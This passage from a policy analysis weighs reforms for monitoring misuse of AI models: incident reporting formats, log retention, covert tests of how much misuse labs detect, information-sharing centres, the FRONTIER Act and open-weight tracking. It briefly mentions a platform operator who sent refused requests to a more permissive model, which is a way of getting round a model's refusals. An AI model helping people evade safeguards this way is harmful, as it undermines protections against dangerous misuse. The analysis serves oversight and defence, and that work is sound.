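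### Weighing the proposals

A common report format is the easiest reform and the least ambitious. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no standard requirements for monitoring or reporting AI incidents and no widely adopted system for near misses, and it proposes a template. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found no agreement on how to compare incidents over time. Near misses matter most for misuse, but the EU's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm. A blocked request for help with a dangerous virus would fall outside it, as would GTG-50020's attempts to reach an unreleased model.

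Sidhu and colleagues also cite a study of AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3 per cent of incidents and automated monitors reported the rest. Those were operational incidents, not deliberate misuse, but labs' investigations also often begin with tips. A format that victims and researchers could also use would be more useful than one designed only for labs.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, and share them with investigators. The paper is about accidents, but the same records would settle most disputes over misuse. Labs can share only the logs they have kept, so the proposal's value depends on the rules for retaining them.

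Outside reviewers could also do something that reading logs can't. They could run harmless imitations of misuse through ordinary accounts, without warning the investigators, and count how many the lab catches. That would measure d in the formula above. If the lab caught 24 out of 30, its detection rate would be 80 per cent, give or take about 14 points:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) ≈ 0.14

Real attackers may be better at hiding than the testers, so the measured detection rate would be an upper estimate. Still, "we found none, and we catch about four in five tests" would be far more informative than "we found none". Of all the reforms, this testing would do the most to make a negative finding meaningful, and a lab could start it without any new law.

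Somebody needs to notice when accounts at different labs belong to the same person, and an analysis centre could do this. The White House's 2025 plan assigned the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI centre and the national cyber director's office to set up an AI information-sharing centre, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The centre had no completion date the following February, according to Nextgov, and dividing the job among three bodies may be one reason. Meserole and IT-ISAC prefer to build on existing channels, and Meserole's organisation and IT-ISAC each run one. They are probably right that trust takes years to build. But no existing channel covers phishing, propaganda and biology together, so extending one would make sense only if it accepted all those subjects and had its own analysts.

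The July draft of the federal FRONTIER Act would have required labs to report incidents within 72 hours, where an earlier bill allowed 15 days, and would have created a public register of large developers, according to the LessWrong post *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*. The bill has changed since and is not law. Fast reporting is useful during an attack, but a biological case like the ones Anthropic described can take weeks to understand, so a report filed within three days would be mostly guesses. Follow-up reports like those banks file would help. The law would also need to protect reporting labs from lawsuits and cover only a narrow list of dangers, or it would lead to excessive reporting, as it has with banks.

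**Tracking open-weight misuse.** Reform would improve this requirement least, because no proposal can recover prompts that nobody received. Security vendors could at least record, in a standard way, every open-weight model they find in malware or on a compromised machine, and hosting services could report the most serious requests they see. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that companies renting out computing power should identify high-risk customers and report them to the government. The proposal was aimed at developers of frontier models. Running a finished model takes much less computing power, so many misusers would fall below any sensible threshold, and those with their own hardware would not be customers at all.

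### The case for relying on private firms, and the case against

Private firms already have the evidence and the staff. Labs can change a classifier the same afternoon an investigator finds a new technique, which no government agency could do. They can also examine their own services without the warrants a government would need, and many users would rather a company read a flagged conversation than the police. Anthropic argues that labs now see threats that governments and international bodies can't, and its biological cases support this. If a state ran the monitoring itself, it would have the kind of surveillance system that some governments in the labs' reports were trying to build.

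The case against relying on labs to monitor misuse rests mainly on the absence of any obligation, rather than on bad faith. Labs can choose whether to look for misuse, keep logs or tell the authorities. Anthropic has chosen to do a good deal, but a new chief executive, financial pressure or legal caution could reverse most of it, and its competitors can choose differently. The operator of the virology platform, for example, sent refused requests to a more permissive model. A determined actor can use the least careful lab with a good enough model, so more diligence at other labs would not improve the monitoring that actor faces.

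ACFCS, an association of financial crime specialists, published an argument for extending bank-style monitoring and reporting to technology companies, because banks see a crime only when the money moves. The same argument applies to AI labs, which may see the crime months earlier. But banks became useful to the police through decades of rules about records, examinations and penalties, and through a large bureaucracy that receives their reports. Voluntary reporting by labs, with nobody assigned to read the reports, would lack both the rules and the bureaucracy.

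On balance, the firms should do the monitoring but should not decide alone how thorough it is. A workable division would leave detection, bans and most ordinary cases to the labs. For the few gravest dangers, the law would set minimum requirements for how long to keep records on the most capable models, what to report and to whom. Independent testers would measure what the labs miss. Even then, nobody would be monitoring a stolen model or an open-weight one on a private machine, so defences there would have to work without knowing who was using the model.
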